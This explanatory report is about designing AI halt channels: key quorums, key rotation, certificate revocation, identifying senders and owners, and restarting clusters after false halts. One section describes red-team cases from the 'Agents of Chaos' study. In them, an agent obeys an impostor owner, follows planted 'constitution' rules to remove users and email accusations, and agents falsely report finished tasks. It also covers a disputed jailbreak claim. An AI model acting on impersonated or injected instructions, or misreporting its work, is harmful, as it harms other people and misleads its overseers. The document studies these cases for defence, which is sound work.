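In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie considers the destruction and theft of the keys used to sign chip licences. An attacker who destroyed every key would permanently disable the chips. Against this, Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several distant places, hardware security modules, and strict control over who can enter the rooms that hold the keys. An attacker who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, so the off-switch would no longer work. Against theft, Petrie recommends the same modules and access controls, plus a quorum of independent parties and different keys for different batches of chips.

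Every backup is one more copy to steal. Encryption helps, but somebody then has to protect the decryption key from both loss and theft.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing the key inside it. An intruder who takes over the server attached to it cannot copy the key, but may be able to make the module sign forged licences. The modules also have a limited life. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, generated a new master key in 2023 but abandoned it because its modules had reached the end of their life, according to slides published by NOG.fi. It generated another key in 2024. Petrie's authoriser could not replace its key, because the public key in its chips is permanent. It would have to keep its modules working, or be able to move the key securely to new ones, for as long as the chips were in use.

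Separate keys for each batch limit the damage from a single theft. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any given key. With one key for the whole fleet, the authoriser has a 1% chance of losing control of every chip. With 20 independently protected keys, it has an 18% chance of losing control of at least one batch, but each batch is a twentieth of the fleet. The average loss is 1% of the chips either way, but with 20 keys, losing all of them is extremely unlikely. This benefit disappears if all the keys are in the same module. To keep each theft below Petrie's threshold of 10,000 chips, a fleet of a million would need more than 100 keys.

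Some of Petrie's alternative security blocks share a secret with the authoriser, so the authoriser has much more to protect. Each block that doesn't use cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits. If a million chips had 100 such blocks each, the authoriser would have to keep 125 gigabytes secret and intact.

### How many holders must agree

Keeping five complete copies of a key makes it very hard to lose but fairly easy to steal, because a thief needs only one copy. A quorum lets the designer balance the two risks. In the simplest version, five people hold different keys and the verifier acts when it has valid signatures from at least k of them.

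Another method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a single key into shares. For a quorum of two, the owner draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two holders can redraw the line and read off the key. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Larger quorums use curves that take more points to determine, and real systems use a form of arithmetic suited to very large whole numbers.

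Suppose each of five keys is unavailable with probability u = 0.05 when the holders need it, and is in the hands of thieves with probability t = 0.02, all independently. A three-of-five quorum cannot act if three or more keys are unavailable, which has probability:

10u³(1 − u)² + 5u⁴(1 − u) + u⁵ ≈ 0.0012

Replacing u with t in the same formula gives a probability of about 0.00008 that thieves hold enough keys to act. The table gives the results for every quorum size.

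| Quorum | Holders cannot act | Thieves can act |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.00003% | 9.6% |
| Two of five | 0.003% | 0.38% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| Four of five | 2.3% | 0.00008% |
| Five of five | 22.6% | 0.0000003% |

When every key holder is needed, one lost share can block the action. For its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research gave three trustees a share each of the key needed to decrypt the result, and required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his share. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that nobody could recover the result, and that the association decided to hold the election again, requiring only two of the three shares. With the probabilities above, that change would cut the chance of being unable to act from 14% to 0.7%, but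 raise the chance that thieves could act from 0.0008% to 0.12%. It also allows two trustees to collude. The association could repeat its vote, but the owner of a chip whose licence key is lost has no equivalent remedy.

### One holder to stop, several to resume

The earlier principle that a system should be easy to stop and hard to restart suggests a smaller quorum for stopping than for restarting. The 5% figure applies only if there is time to find the holders. In an emergency at 3 a.m., perhaps only half would answer within five minutes. A one-of-five quorum would then fail to stop the cluster 3% of the time, a two-of-five quorum 19% and a three-of-five quorum 50%.

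This difference matters because a missed halt is so expensive. Suppose a false halt costs $2m and a missed one $200m, the invented figures used earlier, and there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the cluster needs an urgent stop. If any one holder can stop it, missed and false halts together cost about $0.8m a year on average, still mostly from missed halts. Requiring two holders almost eliminates false halts by thieves but raises the total to about $3.8m. Restarting can usually wait until more holders are awake, so a three-of-five quorum for restarts does little harm and keeps out a thief with one or two keys.

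With operating permissions, the quorum for renewal also determines how many refusals stop the system. As with voting channels, if k of n holders must sign, n − k + 1 refusals block a renewal. If only one of five holders must sign, all five have to refuse, so a single holder who is bribed or misled can keep the system running. If all five must sign, any holder can block renewal, but one who is unreachable on a long flight could also cause a false halt. It is better to require three signatures for renewal and let any one holder stop the system at once by signing a refusal.

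### When the holders fail together

Like the figures for voting channels, these assume that failures are independent. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a single event, such as a court order against the company that employs all five holders, makes every key unavailable. The three-of-five scheme then fails 0.62% of the time, about five times as often as before. If there is a 0.1% chance that a flaw in a shared brand of security module lets thieves take all five keys, the chance of compromise rises about fourteenfold, to 0.11%.

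Keeping key holders far apart protects against a fire or a local power cut, but can make the system depend on travel. ICANN's key ceremonies rely on trusted representatives from around the world. According to NOG.fi, the pandemic prevented them from travelling in 2020 and again in 2021, which delayed the next change of the master key. The holders of keys to a halt channel should be able to act from where they live.

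Lost keys also accumulate if nobody checks for them. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of losing their key permanently. If nobody replaces lost keys, a three-of-five quorum has a 4.6% chance of being unable to act after ten years. If the company tests every key annually and replaces any that are missing, the chance of losing the quorum at any point in the decade falls to about 0.08%.

### Changing keys without losing the channel

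Replacing keys regularly, known as rotation, limits how long a thief can use a stolen key before anyone notices the theft. Rotation can also disable the shutdown channel, as it did for the duty officer whose cluster never received the new key.

The internet's largest example is the master key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. Resolvers, the computers that look up names, hold the public half of this key and use it to check signed answers. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) announced the latest replacement in July 2024 so that software makers could begin distributing it. The new key appeared in the DNS on 11 January 2025. ICANN explains that resolvers that update automatically must then see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. The wait gives the owner time to notice if a thief has used the old key to introduce a false successor.

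ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, 21 months after it first appeared, and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027. More than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key before the switch. ICANN said the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

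Having only 95% of clusters ready for a new key would be poor for a halt channel. A company with 1,000 clusters could have 50 that rejected every halt order after the switch, and nobody would notice. The company should therefore send each cluster a harmless test order signed with the new key, and retire the old key only when every cluster has replied.

A long overlap suits a planned change but not a theft, because the thief can use the old key until the overlap ends. For emergencies, the clusters need to have the public half of a spare key stored in advance, and the private half should be kept where the thief of the first key could not also reach it. The manufacturer would have to build any spare into Petrie's chips, along with a way to retire the original.

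### Cancelling a stolen key

Revoking a key instructs verifiers to stop accepting it before it is due to expire. In a halt-order channel, a thief who can revoke all the owner's keys can prevent the owner from halting the cluster, without forging a halt order. The cluster should therefore reject any request to revoke its last working halt-order key until it has a replacement, and revocation should require a quorum.

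The notice also has to reach the verifier, and the thief has good reason to block it. Web browsers have had this problem for more than a decade. A secure website has a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to that site. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but a browser that hasn't received the revocation notice will accept an impostor as the real site.

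Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser checks with the authority's server whether a certificate is still valid. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* defines "hard fail" as assuming that the certificate is invalid if the server does not respond, and "soft fail" as assuming that it is valid. It favours hard fail wherever possible, but many programs use soft fail, as APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains. Hard fail would block legitimate websites whenever an authority's server was down, and would make those servers attractive targets. The servers also carry a heavy load, with Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, answering about 140,000 requests a second at the start of 2025.

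Soft fail copes with accidental faults, but an attacker who controls the connection can defeat it by blocking the browser's revocation check. The browser gets no reply and accepts the revoked certificate. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, argued on his blog ImperialViolet (2014) that online revocation checks were useless because they slowed browsing without stopping attacks.

Chrome abandoned these checks for most certificates in 2012. Dickson's *Revocation checking for EV server certificates in Chrome* (2022) announced that Chrome would drop them for the most strictly vetted certificates too, mainly because the checks reveal which sites people visit. Google now sends Chrome a list of selected revocations. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), recent lists contain about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or roughly 1%.

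Firefox has gone further, and since version 137 its desktop edition has kept a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in public logs, updated every 12 hours. Downloading the list uses an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Mozilla said it would stop using OCSP in version 142 for certificates that verify only control of a website's name. APNIC's 2026 overview still shows Firefox making OCSP queries, but these may be only for other types of certificate.

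A browser with a local revocation list can check a certificate even if an attacker blocks the authority's server, but the list may be out of date. APNIC reproduces a Let's Encrypt list that was valid for nine days, so a program relying on a saved copy could trust a newly revoked certificate for more than a week.

Some organisations choose hard fail for their internal websites. Microsoft's *Specify if online OCSP/CRL checks are required for local trust anchors* describes an Edge setting that treats a certificate from an organisation's own authority as revoked if the browser can't learn its status. Tenable's *2.18 Ensure 'Require online OCSP/CRL checks for local trust anchors'* recommends the equivalent setting in Chrome, and warns that an OCSP outage will make those sites inaccessible. An organisation that runs its own server can work to keep it available, whereas a browser maker depends on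 other companies' servers.

Certificate authorities are also shortening the life of certificates, so a stolen key is useful for less time even if no revocation arrives. Let's Encrypt is moving from 90 days to 45. APNIC doubts this will help much, since attackers may need only minutes. Langley had proposed certificates that last only a few days, in effect short leases, so that a six-hour outage at the authority would not matter.

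A halt channel can also use a local revocation list, but its designer has to decide what happens when the list is out of date. Accepting a key of unknown status risks a false halt if the key signed a halt order, and a missed halt if it signed a renewal of the operating permission. If a missed halt is much worse than a false one and stopping is safe, the cluster should accept the halt order and refuse the renewal. It therefore needs a different rule for each, whereas a browser maker applies a single rule to all certificates.

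### Emergency recovery accounts

Operators often keep an emergency ("break-glass") account for when normal sign-in fails. For a cluster, this might be a key stored on a device in a safe. The account should not depend on the company's usual login system, because a failure there is one of the most likely reasons to need it. Any use should alert several people, and someone should test the account on a schedule.

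The account also gives thieves another way in. If they have a 1% chance of stealing a recovery key with the same powers as a three-of-five quorum, the chance of compromise rises roughly 130-fold, from 0.008% to about 1%. The company can require a second quorum for the recovery key or limit what the key can do. In a halt-order channel, the key could stop the cluster but not restart it. In a permission channel, the key could issue a single 24-hour permission, which would give the company time to find the missing holders.

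A recovery account that can install new keys needs tighter limits, since a thief could use it to take over the channel permanently. One safeguard is a waiting period in which the remaining holders can object, like the 30 days that resolvers wait before trusting a new key. But a cluster whose halt-order key is lost can't be halted by order during the wait, so its operators need another way to stop it, such as a remote power switch. A cluster whose permission key is lost will stop when its 24-hour permission expires, long before the 30 days are up, unless the recovery key can renew the permission. A waiting period would serve no purpose on Petrie's chips, where the authoriser can recover a lost key only from its backups unless the manufacturer has built in a spare.

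## Senders and owners who are misidentified

A company can keep every key safe and still halt the wrong system. One record links each key or account to a person, and another links each system to its owner. If the first record is wrong, or nobody consults it, the channel may accept a stranger's order as the duty officer's. If the second is wrong, a genuine officer may stop a system that belongs to somebody else. Better proof of who sent an order does not prevent the second error, because a signature can show that the officer ordered cluster 7 to stop even if the misbehaving model is on cluster 17.

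### An agent that trusted a display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty invited researchers tried to break a group of AI agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account, stored files and the ability to run commands. It took most of its instructions through the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris.

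Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and directed the requests to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID was not Chris's and refused again.

The researcher next opened a new private channel under the false name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or the warnings it had produced. This time Ash did not check the user ID, which was still wrong. It accepted the researcher as its owner because of the name and the tone of the messages, and began responding to privileged requests, including one to shut down.

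Accounts of what Ash then did differ. Perez says the agent shut itself down in this case. The paper's summary also lists the shutdown as something Ash complied with, but the screenshot shows Ash only beginning to prepare one. According to the text, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and conversation records, but according to another screenshot's caption, it modified them and saved the changes. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access by adding new instructions to the text that guides the agent.

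There is therefore good evidence that a stranger took control of Ash and got it to alter its files, but weaker evidence that Ash ever shut down. If it did, the shutdown was not permanent, because a researcher fooled Ash with the same trick after the two weeks ended. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise, so an agent's report that it is shutting down is poor evidence that it has stopped.

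The experiment shows that the weakness exists but does not measure how common it is. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one of them succeeded through a new channel. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and an agent built on a different model might have checked the ID both times.

### What a stable identifier fixes

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions, next to the display name. The agent could then check the ID in any Discord channel, including one with no history.

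This helps because an ID is much harder to copy than a name. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the privileged requests arriving through new channels come from impostors, and that an impostor manages to take over the owner's account, and so match the owner's ID, only one time in 100. Every impostor can copy the name, so a matching name leaves the probability that the owner is writing at 50%. A matching ID raises it to 99%.

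Whether 99% is enough depends on the request. With the earlier costs of $2m for a false halt and $200m for a missed one, the agent should halt if the probability that the sender is the owner exceeds about 1%, so the display name alone is enough. If obeying an impostor's request to wipe the agent's memory would be 100 times as harmful as refusing the owner's, the agent should comply only if that probability exceeds about 99%, which a matching ID barely reaches.

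Shapira and colleagues call their fix partial because it works only within Discord. An agent that also takes orders by email and through other services may have no identifier that works across all of them. The agents could also edit their own instruction files, so anyone who persuaded Ash to replace the stored ID would become its owner in every later conversation. It would be safer for a conventional program outside the model to compare the IDs, or check a signature on each order, and forward only the orders that pass the check. With any strict check, however, a system could mistake a genuine controller for an impostor.

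### Valid accounts and borrowed authority

Checking the account doesn't help if its legitimate user is following someone else's instructions. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for running its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on an outside website where the researcher could keep editing it.

The researcher then added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in particular ways. On "Agents' Security Test Day" it was supposed to make other agents shut down, so it sent an agent called Flux a manipulative email. The researcher also added a table of banned members, with alleged offences such as violence, and asked Ash to enforce it as the server's owner. Ash removed several people from the server, including other researchers in the study.

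Those removals were false halts of people's accounts, and Ash had the authority to carry them out. If a company lets an agent issue halt orders, its signature shows which agent sent an order, but not who persuaded the agent to send it. The company could require a human signature too, at least for orders that affect other people's systems. It could also store an approved copy of the agent's rules, so that an outsider's later edits have no effect.

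One kind of misidentification can also lead to the other, when a mistake about the sender results in action against the wrong person. In a later test, a researcher posing as Chris told Ash that a named person was threatening him and asked Ash to ban that person. Ash replied that it was acting immediately, and emailed the accusation to all its contacts and to others outside that list.

One agent refused more than 14 variations of a cruder attempt, in which a researcher sent it fake configuration commands and tags meant to show administrator rights. Shapira and colleagues think the agent responded to the meaning of each request instead of its format or claimed authority. This helps against a forged order to do something harmful, but it may give little protection against a forged shutdown request, because a request to shut down looks harmless.

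### Rules for the model itself

A developer can also use training to shape how a model treats unverified orders. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should normally assume that Anthropic is not taking part in the conversation, and should doubt any unverified claim that a message comes from the company, partly because people may imitate Anthropic to manipulate the model.

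A message from an unverified sender deserves much less suspicion when it asks for more caution than when it tries to remove a restriction. Anthropic gives the example of an operator, a company that builds a product on Claude, whose instructions allow the model to swear. If a message in the user's turn claims to come from the operator and forbids swearing, Claude can comply, because it would stop swearing even if the user had asked.

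Anthropic also wants Claude to pause or stop an action if the request to do so genuinely comes from Anthropic. Claude may express disagreement, but should not ignore the request or try to undermine it. The table shows how these and related rules apply to a request to stop.

| Where the request comes from | How Claude should treat it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, genuinely | Comply, and express any disagreement openly |
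| The operator's standing instructions | Generally comply, as an employee would with a reasonable manager |
| A user's message that claims, without proof, to come from Anthropic or the operator | Trust it no more than any user's message, but with less wariness because it asks for caution |
| An email, web page or tool result that Claude reads during a task | Treat it as information, not as a command |
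| Another AI agent with no authority over Claude | No obligation to comply |

This resembles the principle that stopping should need less proof than starting. It also gives some protection against false halts, since a stranger cannot stop Claude just by planting the word "stop" on a web page. But the rule about pausing depends on whether the request is genuine, which can't be established from the request alone, so something outside the model has to verify the sender.

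Anthropic's constitution argues that an AI should obey a pause because doing nothing is rarely harmful. It also warns that abandoning a task midway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting, as when a surgeon stops partway through an operation. An agent that has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another could do this kind of harm by stopping. For such tasks, the pause order should tell the agent to stop at the next safe point.

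The rules also describe how Claude is meant to behave, and Anthropic, which published the constitution in January 2026, warns that Claude may not always follow it. Some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit the document. In Steinberg and Gal's robot experiments, written instructions to distrust audio also made models ignore most genuine hazard warnings. This suggests that getting a model to reject false messages but heed genuine ones is hard with written instructions alone. Rules inside the model are therefore best used in addition to a channel that can stop the system without its cooperation.

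### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic received a halt order from a known sender but could not readily identify the people it targeted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the arrival time as 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive, issued under export control law, suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer "to ensure compliance" and left its other models running.

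A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to the National Law Review's legal analysis *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order was the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier AI model on national security grounds.

The directive sorted people by nationality, which an ordinary customer account does not establish. A payment card suggests where someone banks and a network address suggests where they are, but neither would correctly classify a French engineer living in Ohio or an American working in Paris. Business customers are even harder to classify. National Law Review points out that requests also reach the models through companies' internal tools and autonomous agents, so one account can cover hundreds of employees of different nationalities. Anthropic cut off everyone instead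 of trying to separate users by nationality.

The effect on customers depended on how they used the models. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian article, reports that Anthropic told developers new sessions in its own products would run on the customer's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable 5, and direct requests to it from other companies' software, would end in an error. Someone starting a new chat could therefore carry on with a different model, while a business that had built Fable 5 into its software had to switch models itself. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI and online safety, said the suspension had affected customers in both Britain and the United States.

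### Both sides' reasons

The government cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details in the directive. The public therefore knows the government's reasoning mainly through Anthropic, the company it acted against. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get round its safeguards.

A serious jailbreak could have justified moving fast. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June but restricted Mythos 5 to selected users, such as cybersecurity defenders and biology researchers. A jailbreak that removed the safeguards could have given anyone with a Fable 5 account the abilities Anthropic had reserved for those users.

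Anthropic denied that the technique was a jailbreak. IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reprints a fuller text of the reply, in which the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours helping to attack the safeguards, and nobody had found a method that worked across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually.

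Anthropic also objected to the standard that the directive implied. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports its argument that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new frontier model. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law, but thought that this action did not meet the requirements of such a process. Anthropic apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding in a post quoted in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

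Whether the directive was a mistake depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down. But the directive did not cover American customers, so for them the withdrawal was a false halt even if the government was right about the danger.

### When it is cheaper to stop everyone

That does not make the withdrawal a bad decision, because sorting customers also produces errors. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and receives an order that covers 30% of them. If it sorts the accounts with a 2% error rate in each direction, 6,000 accounts that should stop will keep running, and 14,000 that should keep running will stop. A full halt stops every covered account but also wrongly stops the other 700,000. It therefore wrongly stops 686,000 more accounts than sorting does, or about 114 for each missed halt it avoids.

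The full halt is cheaper if a missed account does more than 114 times as much harm as a wrongly suspended one. In general, if an order covers a share b of accounts, and sorting misses a fraction q of those and wrongly stops a fraction s of the rest, that ratio is:

(1 − b)(1 − s) / (b × q)

| Share of accounts covered | Sorting errors, each way | Covered accounts left running | Others wrongly stopped by sorting | Others wrongly stopped by a full halt | Harm ratio above which a full halt is cheaper |
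|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 6,000 | 14,000 | 700,000 | 114 |
| 30% | 10% | 30,000 | 70,000 | 700,000 | 21 |
| 1% | 2% | 200 | 19,800 | 990,000 | 4,851 |

Poor records make a full halt more attractive. With a 10% error rate, the ratio falls from 114 to 21, and a provider that can only guess at its customers' nationality may have a higher error rate than that. If each person it fails to exclude could put it in breach of export law, while wrongly suspending a customer requires only an apology, the provider will also tend to stop everyone to limit its own liability, even where this does more total harm to customers.

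The calculation assumes the provider has to choose at once. The provider can also stop everyone first and then restore the accounts it can clear, so that false halts last days instead of weeks. How quickly it can restore them depends on the records it kept before the order arrived.

### When ownership decides who is cut off

Companies are harder to classify than individuals because they can have several owners in several countries. Under a revised usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, access to Claude depends partly on ownership. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Claude is unavailable to people in unsupported regions and to certain entities that are incorporated, headquartered, majority-owned or controlled there.

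A provider can usually look up where a company is incorporated, but majority ownership can be ambiguous. Suppose a firm in an unsupported region owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a customer elsewhere. The firm has a majority at each step, so it can probably control the customer, but its share of the customer's value is only 36%. A provider that judges ownership by control would cut the customer off, while one that judges it by share of value would not. The answer can also change suddenly when someone sells shares.

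In July 2025, shortly after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, Microsoft cut off Nayara's access to its services. Nayara is an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds about 49%. It had paid for the services and argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The EU had sanctioned Nayara by name, so Microsoft had not confused it with another company. The two companies disagreed about whether European sanctions obliged an American supplier to stop serving an Indian customer in India, and a perfect record of Nayara's ownership would not have settled that question.

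Mistaken suspensions are most dangerous when the customer's system controls machinery. The November policy requires that operators of potentially dangerous autonomous equipment can monitor and stop it, and that the equipment remains safe if Claude disconnects. The second requirement limits the damage from a mistaken suspension as well as from a network fault.

### Narrowing the target

Cloud providers call each customer's separate part of a shared service a tenant. A provider that verifies the company behind each tenant at sign-up can act on an order against that company without guessing which tenants belong to it. The record should include the company's registration number, its owners and someone to phone in an emergency. The provider has to repeat the check from time to time because companies merge and change hands.

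A name alone is a poor way to identify a customer. Suppose an order names one company among 100,000 customers, and one in 10,000 of the others has a name similar enough to match. A search would return about ten wrong companies along with the right one, so each match would have only a 9% chance of being correct. A search by registration number should return only one company. The order should also specify the exact system, using an identifier that is never reused, because a company may have many systems and only one may be dangerous.

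Verifying users' identities reduces their privacy. Anthropic could have carried out the June directive more precisely if it had known every user's nationality, but it would have had to collect and protect identity documents from a very large number of people, most of whom would never be subject to an order. A less intrusive method is to have business customers sort their own users, since they often already know their employees' nationalities. If each company put its foreign employees in a separate group with separate credentials, the provider could disable that group without learning who was in it. This method relies on customers being honest and careful, and it doesn't help with individual subscribers.

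Whoever issues a halt order also needs an asset register, which lists each system's identifier, owner, location and key, and what depends on the system. Customers need one too. After the June directive, National Law Review advised companies to check their model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings for anything that still led to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An alias such as "latest model" can direct a program to a suspended model even if the program's owner never chose that model by name.

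If 2% of a register's entries change each month and nobody updates it, about 22% will be wrong after a year. Systems that run on renewable permissions can keep the register up to date by including their identifier and current owner in each renewal request. Systems that run until they receive a halt order don't send renewal requests, so the company has to request these details from them regularly.

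Before a wide halt takes effect, the software can show the officer how many systems it would stop and who owns them, and ask a second person to confirm. Suppose a company has 1,000 clusters and a false halt costs $2m for each. An officer who means to stop one cluster but selects them all causes 999 false halts, costing about $2bn. If one wide order in 50 is such a mistake, and the second person catches 90% of them, the check saves an average of $36m per wide order. The check is worth having if delaying a genuine wide halt costs less than about $37m.

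Some emergencies would do more damage than that in the ten minutes it might take to reach the second person. The channel can therefore immediately stop the systems that the officer has individually identified, and wait for confirmation only before stopping the rest. The designer also has to decide what happens if the second person doesn't answer. If the wide halt goes ahead anyway, an attacker with one stolen key can cause it by keeping that person off the phone. If the halt lapses, an attacker can prevent a genuine one in the same way. The halt should go ahead where stopping is safe and a missed halt would be far worse than a false one.

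## Restarting after a false halt

After an unexpected stop, such as a cluster halting in the middle of a training run, an operator has to restore the system without assuming that the halt was false.

### From the stop to normal service

The operator first has to find out whether the cluster was halted or crashed, because large clusters crash often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours. Because a false halt otherwise looks like a hardware fault, a verifier that stops a cluster should log that it did so and why: a valid order, an order that failed its check, or a lapsed permission.

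The log shows the result of the check but doesn't identify who sent the order. So the operator phones the duty officer on a number stored in advance and asks whether they sent it. The operator should also ask whether anyone knows of a reason to keep the cluster stopped, since a permission can lapse by accident during a real emergency. Waiting for the answer is usually worth it. If 16,384 GPUs cost $3 an hour each (an invented price), an idle hour costs about $49,000. If restarting a dangerous model would cost $200m, an hour's wait is worth the money if it cuts the chance of that mistake by at least one in 4,000.

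Next, before anyone reboots the servers, the operator must copy the order, the verifier's log and clock reading, its list of trusted keys, and the latest checkpoint (the saved state from which training can resume). A reboot would normally erase the servers' main memory, where Meta, for example, temporarily holds diagnostic data on its training jobs (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). The operator should also keep an older checkpoint, in case whoever forged the order tampered with the model.

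Repairing the credential may mean installing the current key, correcting a clock or recovering a lost key from backup. Operators can then send a harmless test order to see whether the channel works again. Switching off the credential check would be quicker, but the cluster would restart with no reliable way to stop it.

The quorum that controls restarts must separately approve the restart. The operator then restores capacity in stages, as happened with Claude Fable 5. A live service can start with 5% of its usual traffic. For a training job that needs every GPU at once, the operator can first test the servers in groups and run a short trial. Power use is another reason for caution. According to a passage from Meta's paper quoted by the software developer Willison, starting or stopping a whole job can change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts in an instant.

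The last step is to find out why the credential failed and which other clusters have the same fault. On a cluster that runs by default, the same fault could cause a missed halt.

### Why a reset must not restart the machine

Machinery designers separate cancelling a stop from restarting the machine. Under the European Union's machinery regulation, an emergency stop must stay in force until somebody deliberately releases it. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it with a second action. According to the switch maker IDEC, the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850 also requires a machine's instructions to tell users to look for the reason for the stop before releasing the device.

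The same standard allows a reset only at the device where someone gave the stop command, according to Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, so a control room cannot cancel every stop in a plant at once. A halt channel should likewise track each halt separately. If an officer's order and a regulator's order have both stopped cluster 7, cancelling the first must leave the second in force. IDEC also describes switches that several workers can each lock with their own padlock, so nobody can reset the machine while one of them is still inside. Engineers investigating a halt could each place a similar hold on the cluster, as long as someone can override a hold whose owner has gone home.

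These rules conflict with the way AI clusters normally recover. Automation handled all but three of the 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training without much manual work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the cluster-management software company Lablup, describes a 504-GPU cluster that typically restarted a failed job after 11 minutes. If a halt order only killed the training programs, the recovery software would restart them. The halt must also leave a "stopped" setting that survives a reboot and that the recovery software must obey but cannot change.

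The EU regulation allows automatic restarts for machines in automatic mode if restarting creates no hazard, but a machine must not start unexpectedly when its power or network returns. A cluster whose permission lapsed during a network fault could resume when it receives a fresh permission, because the issuer has just approved its operation. After a halt order, however, a person should approve the restart. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes an emergency-stop function that engineers can set either to restart automatically or to block restarts, so a safety review should check which setting they chose.

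Retrying does not fix a missing credential. On Lablup's cluster, engineers replaced some hardware but nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the servers could not rejoin the pool. The training job needed 60 of the 63 servers, and its automatic retries failed for hours. The operators later switched to floating licences, which are not tied to particular machines. Of 12 series of automatic retries, four restarted training, three of them at the first retry. Another series failed 30 times in a row. Software could therefore retry once in case the link garbled a message, then call a person.

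### What a false halt costs a training run

A training job that stops abruptly loses everything since its last checkpoint. If halts come at random times, the average loss is half the interval between checkpoints. For N GPUs, a checkpoint interval I and a restart time S, the average cost is:

GPU-hours lost = N × (I/2 + S)

With 30-minute checkpoints and a 20-minute restart, a false halt on 16,384 GPUs wastes 35 minutes, or about 9,600 GPU-hours. The table shows how the loss changes if the job saves its work first or the restart is delayed.

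| What happens | Work lost | Time stopped | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job saves a checkpoint before stopping | None | 20 minutes | 5,500 | $16,000 |
| Abrupt stop, immediate restart | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 9,600 | $29,000 |
| Abrupt stop, two-hour investigation | 15 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 42,000 | $127,000 |
| Abrupt stop, 12-hour wait for a quorum | 15 minutes | 12 hours 20 minutes | 206,000 | $618,000 |

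At this price, a false halt would have to waste about 41 hours to cost the $2m assumed in earlier examples. Most of the cost comes from the time people take to investigate and approve the restart. On Lablup's cluster, manual recoveries took a median of 3.3 hours and up to 53 hours when failures happened at night or at weekends. Automatic recoveries took a median of 1.9 hours, but there were only four of them.

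Measurements from the same cluster fit the formula. The cluster saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours for most of the period. The 23 runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, slightly less than half the interval. Reloading took another 33 minutes on average.

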